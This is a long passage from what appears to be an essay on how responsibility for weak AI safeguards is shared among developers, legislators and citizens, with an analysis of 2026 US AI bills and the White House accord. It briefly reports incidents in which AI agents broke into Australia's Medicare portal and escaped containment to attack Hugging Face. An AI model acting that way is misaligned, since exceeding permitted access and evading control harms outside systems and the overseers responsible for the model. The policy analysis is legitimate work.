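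Such surveys may not give Pasternak the evidence she needs, since people can feel strongly attached to a country and still see their citizenship as something they had to accept. Members of an oppressed minority may have good reason to see it that way even in a democracy. In highly authoritarian states, Pasternak thinks, ordinary citizens should usually not have to pay, and others should pursue the people who share the blame for the state's wrongdoing. So if the Chinese government failed to control a developer such as DeepSeek, most Chinese citizens would owe nothing for it. This protects people who had no say, but it could leave victims without full compensation.

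Suppose the United States had to pay foreigners $3.4 billion because it had failed to require a safeguard, and its 340 million people split the bill equally, at $10 each. *Sharing the costs of political injustices* (Pasternak, 2011) compares equal shares with shares that depend on each citizen's own connection to the policy. Pasternak defends equal shares for at least some democracies. She argues that part of the value of citizenship there comes from forming and pursuing worthy goals together, and that people who value this should also accept the costs when it goes wrong. A citizen who had campaigned for safety laws would still pay $10, but the payment would not mean that she had done anything wrong.

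Jaspers, Stilz and Pasternak therefore give little support for *blaming* the public for weak safeguards. Eric Beerbohm's *In Our Name* (2012) gives more. Beerbohm argues that democratic officials act in citizens' name, so citizens can be accomplices to the officials' wrongs, and that this risk strengthens citizens' obligation to take part in politics. But an accomplice must have contributed something, so anyone blaming citizens would have to establish each one's contribution separately.

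Beerbohm also proposes a division of labour that makes the citizen's task more manageable. Citizens bring moral principles, and lawmakers have to build them into policy. A voter would need a view on whether a company may expose strangers to danger without asking them, but she would not need to understand how a developer isolates its test environment. Her representative would have to work out what her view implies for testing.

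### Responsibility without blame

In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Iris Marion Young (2005) tried to explain why people who buy clothes might owe something to the workers who sew them in dangerous factories. Lewis Gordon, in *Comments on Iris M. Young*, says an earlier article of hers on the subject in effect applies Jaspers's book to the United States and other rich countries.

One of Young's examples is the American retailer J.C. Penney, which bought clothes through an importer. The importer ordered them from a Philippine exporter, whose contractor divided the work among smaller factories and people sewing at home. A factory owner in such a chain could say that competitors would undercut him if he paid his workers more, much as AI developers say their rivals would not wait. Shoppers could truthfully say that they had never met the workers.

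Young called this a structural injustice, in which people, mostly while following accepted rules, together put large groups at risk of domination or deprivation. Under her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to the process shares a responsibility to change it, even if they are not at fault. The responsibility concerns the future, and they can meet it only by acting together, since one shopper's boycott would not improve a factory. Young also used the model to question practices that people usually take for granted. In AI, one such practice is letting a company decide for itself when its tests are good enough.

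Young wanted to keep blame for cases where someone had plainly done wrong. A manager who has workers beaten is guilty of a crime, and the companies that buy from him still bear responsibility. Likewise, a developer that restarts a dangerous test is to blame for doing so, even if millions of people use its products.

Christian Barry and Luara Ferracioli doubt that as many injustices lack a culprit as Iris Marion Young claims. *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* discusses her example of Sandy, a single mother who can't find affordable housing although no landlord has wronged her. Barry and Ferracioli argue that political leaders decided how much to invest in social housing, and that those leaders and their supporters can be responsible for choosing badly. The same is true of a missing AI law, because some legislators voted against it and others never proposed it, even though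 its absence may look like the result of a complicated system.

### Five people with different amounts to do

Young's posthumous book, *Responsibility for Justice*, uses four considerations to judge what people owe. Power is a person's influence over the process. Privilege is how much they gain from it, which usually also makes it easier for them to change their habits. Interest is their stake in seeing it change, and collective ability is how readily they can act with others. Here is how these considerations might apply to five people.

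| Person | Power | Privilege | Interest | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI engineer | Can question a test or refuse to work on it, but rarely sets the release date | High pay from the technology | Shares the danger, though her pay may depend on speed | High, because colleagues know the risks and are hard to replace |
| Investor | A large fund can press the board, but a small shareholder can't | Profits if the company grows | Could lose money in an accident or from a delay | Can vote with other shareholders |
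| Legislator | Can propose laws and demand evidence | A public salary, staff and access to experts | Wants to protect voters and keep her seat | High, through parties and committees |
| Paying user | Can complain or cancel | Enjoys the product and can often switch cheaply | Wants it to be safe | Low, unless users organise |
| Citizen who does not use AI | Can vote and petition | Gains little directly | Faces some of the risks without the product's benefits | Depends on local groups |

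Legislators have the most to do, because they can impose a rule on every company at once. Engineers come next, since they may know about a missing safeguard long before anyone outside the company does. More than 1,000 employees showed they could act together by signing the July letter on the pace of AI development. However, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may have made speaking out seem riskier, whatever the reason for the dismissals. An engineer who needs her job to stay in the country can reasonably take fewer risks than one who could retire.

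The citizen who doesn't use AI is the hardest case for Young, who thought that responsibility comes from taking part in a process, not from living under the same constitution. Unless her pension fund owns shares in an AI company, for example, this citizen might owe nothing. Mattias Gunnemyr, in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, objects that people can have a duty to stop an injustice they take no part in. Campaigners against fur farming usually don't wear fur, but few people would say they are mistaken to campaign. He would instead consider whether someone caused the harm, was morally responsible for it, benefits from it, has ties to the victims, or can do something about it without unreasonable sacrifice. A citizen who doesn't use AI can still vote and petition, so she owes something, though much less than the engineer.

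It is also awkward to demand more of people because they have an interest in change, since victims usually have the greatest interest. Gunnemyr reports that the philosopher Carol Gould objected that Young's model comes close to blaming victims. Young answered that victims know most about the harm, and that outsiders who ignore them may make things worse. This is a good reason to listen to a family that a chatbot has harmed, but a poor reason to criticise the family for not campaigning, even if the criticism is described as constructive.

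### Citizens who let the chance go by

Suppose a citizen could easily have joined a campaign for outside inspection in 2025 but did nothing. In Young's model, she has a responsibility to act in 2026, and if she still does nothing, she has a responsibility to act in 2027. Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, objected that this excuses people's past failures, and argued that someone who puts off a duty for too long may deserve blame.

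Barry and Ferracioli add that a model that always disregards past conduct is unfair to those who acted in time. They imagine a country that can't afford to improve its workers' conditions because it wasted money on its military. If only present capacity matters, that country can ask more prudent countries to bear a larger share of the cost. People would also have less reason to act promptly if they knew they would face no penalty for delay.

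Young could accept Nussbaum's point without giving up much. She compared political responsibility with the responsibilities of a parent or a chief executive. As Gunnemyr observes, a new chief executive must deal with financial trouble that began before she arrived, and we can blame her if she ignores it. Citizens may likewise be to blame for doing nothing about weak safeguards, even if they are blameless for inheriting them. This brings back some of the blame that Young wanted to avoid, but citizens would hardly have a duty if it were impossible to fail in it.

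Voters may also be responsible for how they voted, not only for failing to act. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* criticizes Young's model for playing down the culpability of the American people for re-electing George W. Bush and thereby voting to continue the Iraq war. The 2024 presidential election is a comparable case for AI. The Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and Donald Trump repealed it on his first day in office. Someone who voted for him because of that promise shares more responsibility for the loss of the safeguard than someone who voted on grocery prices and had never heard of the promise. However, an election result can't show how many voters of each kind there were.

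### How much one person can owe

Almost everyone takes part in many harmful processes, including those that produce cheap clothes and those that warm the climate. If a citizen has four hours a month for public causes and 20 causes have a claim on her, she can give each one 12 minutes. She would do far more good by choosing one or two.

Young agreed that nobody can work on every injustice, and in later work she left people considerable freedom to decide how to meet their responsibilities. Gunnemyr compares this with a parent's responsibility to see that her children learn to swim, which leaves her to decide how and when. This freedom makes the duty bearable but hard to enforce. Someone who has never spoken about AI may spend his weekends running a homeless shelter, so his silence doesn't prove that he is a bad citizen. Others can't fairly condemn him without knowing much about the rest of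 his life, and no inquiry into an AI accident will have that information about an entire electorate.

A legislator has less freedom than other citizens to choose which issues to follow. If she sits on the committee that oversees AI, she can't neglect AI just because she cares more about housing. Her duty is also specific enough to test, for example by asking whether she read the evidence and how she voted.

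People who can't act at all are excused. Gunnemyr separates them from people who could act but have something more important to do. Someone too ill to leave her bed has no duty to attend a council meeting. A father with two jobs may have such a duty, but looking after his children can outweigh it. The distinction matters when circumstances change. If the father later has free evenings, he no longer has that reason to stay at home.

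The complaint that one vote changes nothing is a weaker excuse than either of these, because a person who can't change a law alone may be able to change it with others. But this depends on whether others would join. Residents of the Ohio towns that restricted data centers had petitions to sign and neighbours who knew how to draft them. There may be no such group working on AI model testing. Founding one would be a lot to ask of an ordinary citizen, but it would be reasonable to expect her to sign a sensible petition brought to her door.

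### What a citizen could not have known

*In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich, 2023) describes a lifeguard, Anne, who pulls a drowning infant from a pool and performs standard CPR. The infant dies, but would have lived if she had used the procedure for infants. Anne didn't know that procedure because she had left her training early to smoke, although she realised that she might miss something important. She is culpable for her ignorance. It is harder to say whether she is also culpable for the death, but she seems less culpable than a lifeguard who knew the right procedure and didn't bother to use it.

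Like the bank guard who forgot to check a door, Anne had a job that required the knowledge, and she could have got it by staying ten more minutes. A legislator who skips a briefing on AI and then votes on a safety bill is in much the same position. But most citizens have no comparable job, and they would need many evenings to acquire the knowledge. Even the liability that Barry and Ferracioli defend covers only people who can learn about possible reforms, and act on them, without great sacrifice.

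Citizens have a much better excuse for not acting when a company withholds information. Nobody outside OpenAI could have objected to the decision to restart its cyber tests on 7 July, because nobody outside knew about it. Whoever withheld the information is responsible for the public's ignorance, so a company can't hide a danger and later blame citizens for not reacting.

But people can know that a company is withholding information without knowing what it is. Someone who reads that developers test their own models and choose what to publish knows that she is relying on the companies' word. She can't demand that a company fix a flaw she has never heard of, but she can support a law that would let an independent inspector look for flaws. Secrecy is therefore a better excuse for not speaking up about a particular danger than for ignoring the secrecy itself.

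Citizens may also ignore information that is available to them. A newspaper might report that a bill would require outside inspection and that the local representative opposes it. The article takes five minutes to read, so a voter who sees the headline and turns the page because she would rather not know has a poor excuse. She would have a good excuse if she had missed the article among hundreds of others.

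### People without a vote

Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, but their elections largely determine the law that applies to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta when they train and test models in the United States. When an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, Australians had no vote over the company's main regulator. They do elect the government that ran the portal, so under the argument from authority they can be answerable for Australian safeguards, but not for how OpenAI monitored its agents in California.

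Foreigners can still have responsibilities of another kind. Young's model applies to anyone who takes part in a harmful process, wherever they live, so a paying user in Sydney owes about as much as one in Chicago. In *Individuals as Agents of Justice*, Maeve McKeown develops Young's model into a responsibility to take part in global civil society, which would include cross-border campaign groups. An Australian can join such a group to put pressure on an American company, although the company and its government have less reason to fear her than to fear an American voter.

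Young also explains why Americans owe something to foreigners. She draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argues that we have obligations to everyone whose activities our own depend on. AI developers rely on chip makers in Taiwan and on people in poorer countries who label data, so developers and their customers can hardly deny that they have obligations to these workers when something goes wrong.

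Adam Raine died at 16, too young to vote. A teenager can write to a politician or join a protest, but it would be unreasonable to hold him responsible for the law that was supposed to protect him. Younger children owe nothing, and Gunnemyr agrees with McKeown that they are probably exempt even if they take part in an unjust process, because they are not fully able to answer for what they do.

Future people are in the weakest position, since they can't vote, campaign or complain. O'Neill's argument does not obviously cover them, because today's developers do not rely on their work. A simpler principle covers them better: people should not impose a serious danger on others who cannot refuse it. It also covers foreigners and children, whether or not they can vote.

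A developer's claim that the public accepted a risk is true, at most, of the people who had a say. In 1977 the citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, could accept a laboratory on behalf of the city, but a dangerous organism that escaped could have spread to people elsewhere. Voters have some right to risk their own safety, but they owe more care to the other people their vote exposes, such as children and people on other continents, than they owe themselves.

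## Following accountability through elected government

### The chain from voter to developer

When developers claim the public accepted a risk, they usually mean that elected officials allowed it. Voters choose a legislature, the legislature gives an agency powers over an industry, and the agency supervises the companies. Political scientists call this a chain of delegation. Accountability should run in the opposite direction, with the company answering to the agency, the agency to the legislature and the legislature to the voters.

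At each link, whoever handed over the authority needs information about how the other party used it, a clear idea of who was responsible, and a sanction that works in practice.

| Link | Information | Clear bearer of responsibility | Usable sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters and legislature | How members voted, and which bills never got a vote | A party or member who could have passed the law | Defeat at the next election |
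| Legislature and agency | Hearings, audits and the agency's reports | An agency whose mandate covers AI | Changes to its budget or powers |
| Agency and developer | Test results, inspections and incident reports | A company with a specific legal duty | A fine, or an order to stop |

When one part of this system of accountability fails, the other parts can become useless. For example, if no agency has the power to stop a dangerous test, well-informed voters can punish the legislators responsible after an accident, but that can only help prevent the next one.

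From the start, voters had little information about what the Senate was learning about AI. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, organised nine "AI Insight Forums" where senators heard from technology executives and others. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that the press and public could not attend and that the Senate has released no comprehensive record. Hickok and Rotenberg had urged Schumer to hold open hearings, and they think the secrecy is partly why so many AI bills failed. That is hard to prove, and Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Senators may also have asked franker questions in private. But voters still can't find out what the executives told their senators about the dangers, and neither can an inquiry that relies on the public record.

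### Why voters can't punish a failure that many offices share

In *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting* (1993), the political scientists G. Bingham Powell and Guy Whitten tried to explain why voters seemed to punish governments for a bad economy in some countries but not in others. They studied 102 elections in 19 industrial democracies between 1969 and 1988, and sorted the countries by how easily voters could tell who was responsible for policy. Responsibility was less clear if, for example, several parties governed in coalition, the opposition controlled a second chamber or chaired legislative committees, or members of the governing party often voted against it. The economy affected how well governments did in elections where responsibility was clear, but made little difference where it was unclear.

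Voters in the second group of countries may have cared just as much about jobs and prices but not known whom to vote against. So a legislator who escapes punishment for neglecting AI can't conclude that voters approved. The comparison is limited because people notice when prices rise but usually can't see that a laboratory lacks a safeguard. Clear responsibility is probably necessary for voters to punish such a failure, but it isn't sufficient.

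Responsibility for AI in the United States was unusually clear in 2025 and 2026, when Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, though a minority of senators could still block most bills. It will soon be less clear. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the midterms gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. If no AI law passes in 2027, each party will be able to blame the other, with Democrats citing the veto and Republicans citing the contents of the bill.

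Congress also spreads responsibility among its committees. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, an Associated Press story, describes Senator John Hickenlooper's proposal to bring the Senate's AI work into one committee. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," he said. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, replied that taking AI away from existing committees makes no sense. Some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a similar panel to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. A single committee might do no better at passing laws, and lobbyists could focus their efforts on it, but voters would find it easier to see who had let a bill die.

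### Why control often comes late

Legislators can also argue that they didn't know what to regulate. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that makes this argument plausible. Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, jobs, investments and other technologies depend on it, so change is slow and expensive. A city with a few dozen cars could easily have limited them, but nobody then could have described the traffic, suburbs and pollution to come.

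AI legislation has followed this pattern fairly closely. The Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, says that Representative Lori Trahan backed a federal safety bill after Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do in cyberattacks. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, a power to halt a company's internal use of a model was once politically impossible but became a serious proposal after the Hugging Face breach. By then the developers had become much richer and better able to influence the law. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

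Since people will make mistakes about new technologies, Collingridge wanted them to look for errors early and to prefer decisions that they could easily reverse. The dilemma therefore only partly excuses legislators. In 2023 they could hardly have written detailed rules for swarms of agents, but they could have required companies to report incidents and admit inspectors, which would have been useful whatever the danger turned out to be. The dilemma is an even poorer excuse for revoking President Biden's order on sharing test results, because a government that doesn't know the danger has reason to keep a source of information about it.

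### Dahl's case against guardians

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that legislators' and voters' lack of knowledge does not justify leaving decisions to experts. He thought Americans had never controlled their country's nuclear strategy, because a small group of officials and advisers had made the main decisions. He called rule by such people guardianship, after the philosophers in Plato's *Republic*, who govern because they supposedly know best.

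Guardians would need technical knowledge, an understanding of which ends are worth pursuing, and the virtue to pursue them even against their own interests. Dahl argued that experts have at most the technical knowledge, usually in one narrow field. A physicist can calculate how many people a warhead would kill, but is no better than a nurse at deciding how many deaths a threat of retaliation could justify. Nuclear strategy also relied on guesses about how leaders would behave in a war that nobody had fought, so even the technical experts knew less than they seemed to. People with power over others also tend to start serving themselves.

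The best reply is that voters can't judge some choices. Engineers have to determine whether a test environment will hold 1,200 agents, and OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June could not have waited for a public vote. The moral and technical parts of a decision are also hard to separate. Even if voters agree that a test should have less than a one in a million chance of killing anyone, they can't tell whether a particular test meets that standard, so whoever estimates the risk will largely decide whether the test goes ahead.

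Dahl could accept much of this, because he allowed citizens to delegate decisions to experts as long as the citizens kept the final say and could take the authority back. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he also proposed that about a thousand randomly chosen citizens study a difficult issue for a year or so and publish their conclusions. The citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, did something similar with far fewer people.

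AI companies that set their own limits partly fit both descriptions. Deciding how to isolate a test is technical work that voters could sensibly leave to them, but when they decide how much danger to strangers is acceptable, they are acting as guardians. Their claim to that role is weaker than that of the nuclear officials Dahl criticised, because those officials worked for an elected president and nobody delegated this decision to AI companies. Plato also barred his guardians from owning private property so that they would have no interests of their own to serve, whereas AI companies have shareholders and compete for customers.

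An elected government might do worse than the companies, and the Trump administration's conduct gives that worry some force. This is a reason for courts and other checks on officials, but it does not give executives the authority to decide for everyone else.

### Campaign money from the companies under regulation

AI companies also try to influence who writes the rules. Two networks of political groups backed candidates in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and Anthropic pledged $20 million to the network in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

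| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Candidates who won | 10 | 41 |
| Win rate | 59% | 85% |

Leading the Future's higher win rate in the last row doesn't show that it spent its money better, because a group can raise its win rate by backing candidates who would win anyway. If 41 of its candidates would have won without its help, its money changed no results, despite the 85% win rate. If only seven of Public First's candidates would have won anyway, its money gained three seats, despite the lower win rate. Both assumptions are invented, and nobody can observe who would have won without the money. But Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, relays a WIRED report that most of the roughly $10 million Leading the Future spent in the general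 election went to safe seats, where the party's candidate was almost sure to win. In South Carolina's Senate race, which it expected to be competitive, its groups spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate, who lost.

Donating to a candidate in a safe seat can still be useful, because the winner may take the donor's calls. NDTV Profit points out that access is most useful to a group that wants to block a law. Supporters of regulation need a majority in the House, usually 60 senators, and the president's signature, while opponents need to win at only one of these stages. Members with safe seats also tend to stay long enough to lead committees.

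The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Other legislators may still have taken the spending as a warning against backing safety laws. If so, the warning soon weakened somewhat. Brockman cancelled a second $25 million donation after OpenAI's employees complained, and Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into politics, according to a report quoted by thezvi. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he later came out in favour of state AI regulation.

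Public First's side has some self-interest too. A member who won with its help may find it awkward to reject a bill Anthropic has drafted, even if she thinks the bill is too weak. Companies can also affect legislation without helping anyone win an election. Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service, relayed a claim by unnamed sources that three senators were close to proposing an AI safety bill but that disagreements with Anthropic had put the bill on hold. If that is true, one company had a great deal of influence over a bill that would regulate it.

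Legislators do need to hear from developers, who understand the technology and will have to comply with the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objects that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposed federal framework, such as outside audits and evaluations of severe risks, rely on methods that don't exist yet. A legislator who didn't know this could pass the framework in good faith and leave an agency with nothing to enforce. But the think tank found this problem by reading a proposal that OpenAI had published. Critics can't do the same when a company gives draft legislation to a few congressional offices in private.

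### What five companies ask for

Pielemeier and colleagues compared the policy statements of five large developers. Microsoft's position comes from a 2023 paper, so it may be out of date.

| Company | Who could stop a release | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency, if the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe | Independent assessors, possibly assigned at random |
| OpenAI | Not stated, though an existing federal centre would lead testing | Independent audits under state laws |
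| Google | No government power to block at its own discretion. Developers would certify their own models to an industry-funded body that the government supervises | Annual audits, at first of whether a company followed its own process |
| Microsoft | A regulator that licenses models before deployment | Testing as part of licensing |
| Meta | The company. It rejects review before release, but would give the government partly trained models and technical staff | Doesn't mention external audits |

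The most important difference is what happens if the government does nothing. Under Microsoft's licensing proposal, a model stays off the market until a regulator approves it. Under Anthropic's, a company can release a model unless the government blocks it. A slow or timid agency would therefore hold back a safe model under Microsoft's proposal and let through a dangerous one under Anthropic's. Licensing also makes it easier to tell who was responsible, because an official has to sign the approval.

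Google's proposal is harder to classify. If a company must certify its own model, others can hold it to account for that certification, and it might face a penalty if the certification is false. But if the auditors check only whether the company followed its own process, a company with a lax process could pass.

OpenAI doesn't say who could halt a release. This omission matters because OpenAI wants the federal centre to become the government's main testing body, and a body that can find a danger but can't act on it adds information to the chain of accountability without adding a sanction. OpenAI would leave more to the states than the other companies would. It describes state laws as a bridge to a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

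### Anthropic's draft bill and the route to a stop order

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been giving to congressional offices. The bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and accept independent evaluation. It would also have created a power to halt the development, release or internal use of a model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, Wiblin and the critics whom thezvi quotes describe these steps.

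1. An evaluator registered with the Commerce Department finds an imminent risk and reports it to the department within 72 hours. The developer may pay the evaluator, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.
2. The Commerce Secretary sets out in detail how the model could cause a catastrophe and when, and why no milder measure would prevent it.
3. The department asks the federal district court in Washington, D.C., for an order. No other agency or official may halt the model on their own.
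4. A judge decides the case from scratch, without deferring to the department, and considers the harm that an order would do to the developer.
5. The order expires after 45 days. To renew it, the department has to prove the whole case again.

The risk must also threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and it must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026) also lists automated research that makes these dangers worse.

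If an evaluator thought a model had a 90% chance of seriously injuring 40 people next week, the government could not use this power, because 40 is below the threshold. A 10% chance of a model killing everyone next year amounts to more than 800 million expected deaths, but Wiblin says it is unclear whether such a risk would be "present or impending", as the draft requires. To keep a dangerous model shut down for a whole year, the department would have to win nine times.

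The procedure is also slow. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. An evaluator who noticed it at the start and took the full 72 hours to report it would have told the department at about the time the attack ended, and the department would still have had to prepare its case. The procedure is better suited to a model that a company plans to release next month than to agents that have already escaped.

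In its June framework, Anthropic had proposed an agency that could itself block a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's draft instead required an imminent risk and made the department go to court. It was also weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced on 23 July. That bill would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order to suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would also require evaluators to be licensed, which Anthropic's draft did not.

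### The limits on states

States would have lost their transparency rules for AI developers, but they could still have protected children and whistleblowers, and people could still have sued under state common law.

It is less clear whether states would have kept their power to stop a model. The draft lists a power to halt models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, apparently as one that states would lose. But Wiblin noticed that the clause isn't linked to the part of the bill that overrides state law, so as written, states would have kept the power. He suspects a drafting mistake, since the clause would otherwise have no purpose. In thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode also reads it as an attempt to stop states from suspending models, and calls that part outrageous.

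This is a practical question because the eight states that sued OpenAI in October want a court to forbid further tests of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. If Congress had passed the draft with the clause attached, those states might have lost the power to seek such an order.

In June, Anthropic also said that Congress should not override state law unless the federal law was "at least as strong as the framework we are proposing today," The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports. Bores argues that the draft does not meet this condition because it is weaker than the framework and, in some places, than existing state law.

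### The critics and Anthropic's answer

Calvin thinks the bill would leave people less protected against catastrophe than they are now. But Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI calls it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies have offered, though he wants the government to license evaluators. Otherwise, he says, evaluators will compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for regulation, praises the access evaluators would get but objects that companies could write and relax their own safety standards.

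People who want less regulation also criticized the bill. *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026) ("Anthropic will rewrite part of its AI bill after criticism from specialists") reports that David Sacks, who used to oversee AI policy at the White House, thought the bill's definition of a frontier model could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups.

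Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied on 18 October. He said the draft turned the June framework into legal language for discussion and did not include everything the company wanted. The $1 billion and 50-person thresholds came from California law, and Anthropic was willing to reconsider them. He promised to clarify the states' role, including their power to set standards for evaluators and to regulate whether a company can shut down its models. Wiblin objects that this still doesn't let a state order a company to shut them down. Cimino also said Anthropic was looking for ways to prevent developers from shopping for lenient evaluators.

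Cimino pointed to changes made after the summer's incidents. The draft covered a company's internal use of a model and required a report when a model broke containment and got into outside systems. thezvi complains that an incident like the Hugging Face one would not reach the thresholds and so would trigger nothing. By Cimino's account, such an incident would have to be reported, though thezvi may be right that it would not trigger a stop order.

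Cimino's main defence of the high standard of proof is that officials could abuse a power to halt models. Anthropic has reason to worry about such abuse. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that the Trump administration banned the company from Pentagon contracts in February. In June, export controls forced it to take two models offline for more than two weeks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. But Cimino says the bill would leave export controls in place. The draft would therefore restrain officials with an honest worry about a model more than those who wanted to punish Anthropic, because the latter could use export controls again and avoid the court's difficult procedure.

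Cimino compared the procedure with emergency powers over dangerous workplaces. thezvi replies that under workplace safety law, a court can issue a temporary order before the employer is notified of the case. The order lasts at most five days, after which the employer gets a hearing. The same arrangement would suit AI, because a company would lose only a few days if an order were mistaken, while wrongly refusing one might be impossible to reverse. Wiblin suggests that state attorneys general should also be able to petition the court in Washington. A judge would still check the power, but its use would no longer depend on one Commerce Secretary, who might never use it out of loyalty or neglect.

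### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check these controls, work with an independent outside evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole system. The accord is voluntary, but according to the text it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

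Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government doesn't appoint the auditor and that there is no common testing method. By Bovens's definition, the companies have created forums that can question their engineers, but these are each company's own board and an auditor it hires, neither of which answers to the public. The accord may still have some legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers, and a broken public promise can count as deception. But the commission would have to decide to bring a case.

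The companies have since accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December they agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance. The deadlines make the accord more useful to a judge, who can now check whether a company kept its promises on time, but they don't create a penalty for a company that misses one.

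### Congress since the midterms

Congress has taken only preliminary steps since the election. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and investigate any AI accidents. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Lau and colleagues cite a report that the new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. That would remove much of the objection to preemption, because states would keep any stronger protections, but developers would still face different rules in different states.

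Other members' proposals would put different officials in charge. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary the power to stop a model, while the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would pause advanced development until Congress had created a new agency. If Congress passed several of these bills without coordinating them, each official could assume that another would act, and voters would face the problem that Powell and Whitten described. More than one official can hold the power safely if the law specifies who must act first and who takes over if the first does not.

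### When government changes who is responsible

Government can take some responsibility away from a developer by making the decision itself. The US Supreme Court set out a fairly exact test for this in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia, and the co-pilot drowned because he couldn't open an escape hatch that opened outwards against the water. His father sued the manufacturer. The Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government about any dangers that only the contractor knew of.

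The rule applies to military equipment, but its conditions are a good guide for AI. If an agency ordered OpenAI to run a cyber test in a particular way after hearing everything the company knew, the agency would bear most of the responsibility for the test's design. If the agency had merely allowed the test, or OpenAI had not told it about the warnings from May and June, the responsibility would stay with OpenAI. None of the 2026 arrangements comes close to meeting these conditions. The White House accord contains no precise specifications, so a company can't use Trump's signature as a defence.

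More often, government adds its own responsibility without reducing the developer's. At Three Mile Island, the regulator's neglect didn't excuse the utility for training its operators badly. Officials who sued states over their AI laws, or legislators who blocked a federal one, can be responsible for the lack of an inspection while the company remains responsible for its own testing. The officials' or legislators' share is larger if they knew what the safeguard was for and had no replacement for it.

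Developers and governments can both escape accountability when a law replaces one check with another that is too difficult to use. Suppose Congress had passed Anthropic's draft with its limits on states in full effect, and a model then caused a disaster that developed too gradually to seem imminent. The company could say that nobody had ordered it to stop. The Commerce Secretary could say that the evidence had never met the legal standard, the judge that no case had reached the court, and the states that Congress had taken away their power to act. All of these statements could be true, so an inquiry would have to look further back, to the people who wrote and voted for the law that made them possible.

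## Dividing the responsibility and attaching remedies

When developers, a government and the public have all contributed to a disaster, a judge may have to decide how much responsibility each bears. Mathematicians have proposed rules for dividing responsibility, but different rules can give different answers about the same event.

### Shares by average contribution

Suppose two developers, A and B, a government and the public all do nothing to prevent a disaster, and a dangerous model causes one. In the first version, there were two ways to prevent it. Both developers could have held back, or the government could have stopped them with the public's backing.

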